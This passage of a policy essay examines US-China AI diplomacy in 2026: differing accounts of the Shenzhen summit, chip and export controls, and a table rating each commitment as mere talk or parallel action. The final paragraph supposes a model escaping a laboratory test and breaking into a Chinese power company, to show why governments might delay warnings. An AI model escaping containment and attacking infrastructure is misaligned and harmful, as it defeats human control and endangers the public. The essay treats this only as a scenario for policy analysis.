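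The Chinese account mentions neither agreement. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua also reported that Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xi still used the term "artificial intelligence", regardless of what he agreed to in September. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) made the same comparison using the foreign ministry's account and found no specific safety mechanism in it.

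The presidents also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three issued a joint text, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In it, they say that a nuclear war must never be fought and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The dialogue has no timetable, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration does not mention AI, though it would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima commitment on human control or extend it to Russia.

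Chinese accounts can leave something out without denying it. Xinhua's report of the bilateral meeting also omits Iran, which Trump raised in his opening remarks in front of reporters. Xi's remark about human control is at least compatible with what Bessent described, and Beijing had already accepted that principle for nuclear weapons.

The Americans have not reliably described Xi's views on AI. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The evidence from Shenzhen shows at most that both presidents like the idea of humans staying in charge, and that the American side left believing, or wanting to say,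 that this covered major military operations. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how this would work.

In Lima in 2024, the two governments made a narrow promise and put it in writing in the same words. The 2026 promise is much broader, but it is recorded mainly in two television interviews.

### Meanwhile, the race

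On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power. In the interview announcing the agreement on military AI, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle AI.

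A month earlier, on 16 October, China's commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. That aim may be sincere, since a government worried about terrorists would want such a rule. The controls would also help China keep its best work at home, and the two purposes are hard to separate, as they are with the American chip controls.

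Shortly before the May summit, a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says it appeals to poorer countries by promising to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American firms.

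A more hopeful reading is possible. China suspended eight kinds of contact over Taiwan in 2022, but it did not respond to chip controls by cancelling the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi went to the airport to greet Trump. AI talks have thus survived at least one deliberate blow to China's AI industry. But chip controls are an old grievance, and both leaders wanted the summit for trade reasons, so this was a weak test of whether the talks can survive a dispute.

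### What has either side given up?

The table places each step on the five-level scale and notes who has vouched for it.

| Step | Who has confirmed it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023: governments will talk about AI risk | Both | Talk |
| Geneva, May 2024: one day of talks | Both, in separate accounts | Talk |
| Lima, November 2024: humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Both, in matching words | Parallel action |
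| Beijing, May 2026: a protocol to keep models from nonstate actors | Bessent | Talk |
| New York, September 2026: the first AI talks under Trump | Both | Talk |
| Washington, September 2026: the alert channel | Both | Talk, until somebody uses it |
| November 2026: an exchange of testing methods | Bessent, as an expectation | Talk |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: "minimum guardrails" | Trump | Talk |
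| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans in major military decisions | Bessent | Talk, or parallel action if both armies already comply |

Neither country has given up a competitive advantage by taking these steps. Bessent came close to saying this when he told CNBC that the military agreement would survive the race for AI supremacy because it had "nothing to do with competition".

The nearest thing to a sacrifice, though it is not on the list, is the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. The chip could help China catch up, yet Washington allowed the sales as part of its trade dealings and did not ask for any safety promise in return. China then bought very few. Lee thinks its leaders were divided between companies that badly needed the computing power and officials who feared depending on an American supplier. The United States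 had made a concession on chips, which matter most in the race, but the Chinese government suspected that accepting it would leave China weaker, an unusually clear case of Grieco's worry about relative gains.

Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, suggested that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella", so that it could share in the defensive use of models like Mythos to protect its critical infrastructure. This would be substantial cooperation, because it would mean helping a rival close security holes that American spies might be using. Nothing the two governments have announced since goes nearly that far.

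Using the alert channel might eventually require a smaller sacrifice of the same kind. Suppose a model escapes from a test in a Californian laboratory and breaks into a Chinese power company. To be useful, an American warning would have to identify the flaw the model exploited so that Chinese engineers could fix it. The warning would also reveal roughly what the laboratory's newest system can do, and give Beijing a grievance and a propaganda victory. American officials would therefore have good reasons to wait and see whether anyone noticed. Chinese officials would have the same reasons if a Chinese model broke into an American company, and officials in Wuhan and Beijing acted on similar reasons in January 2020.
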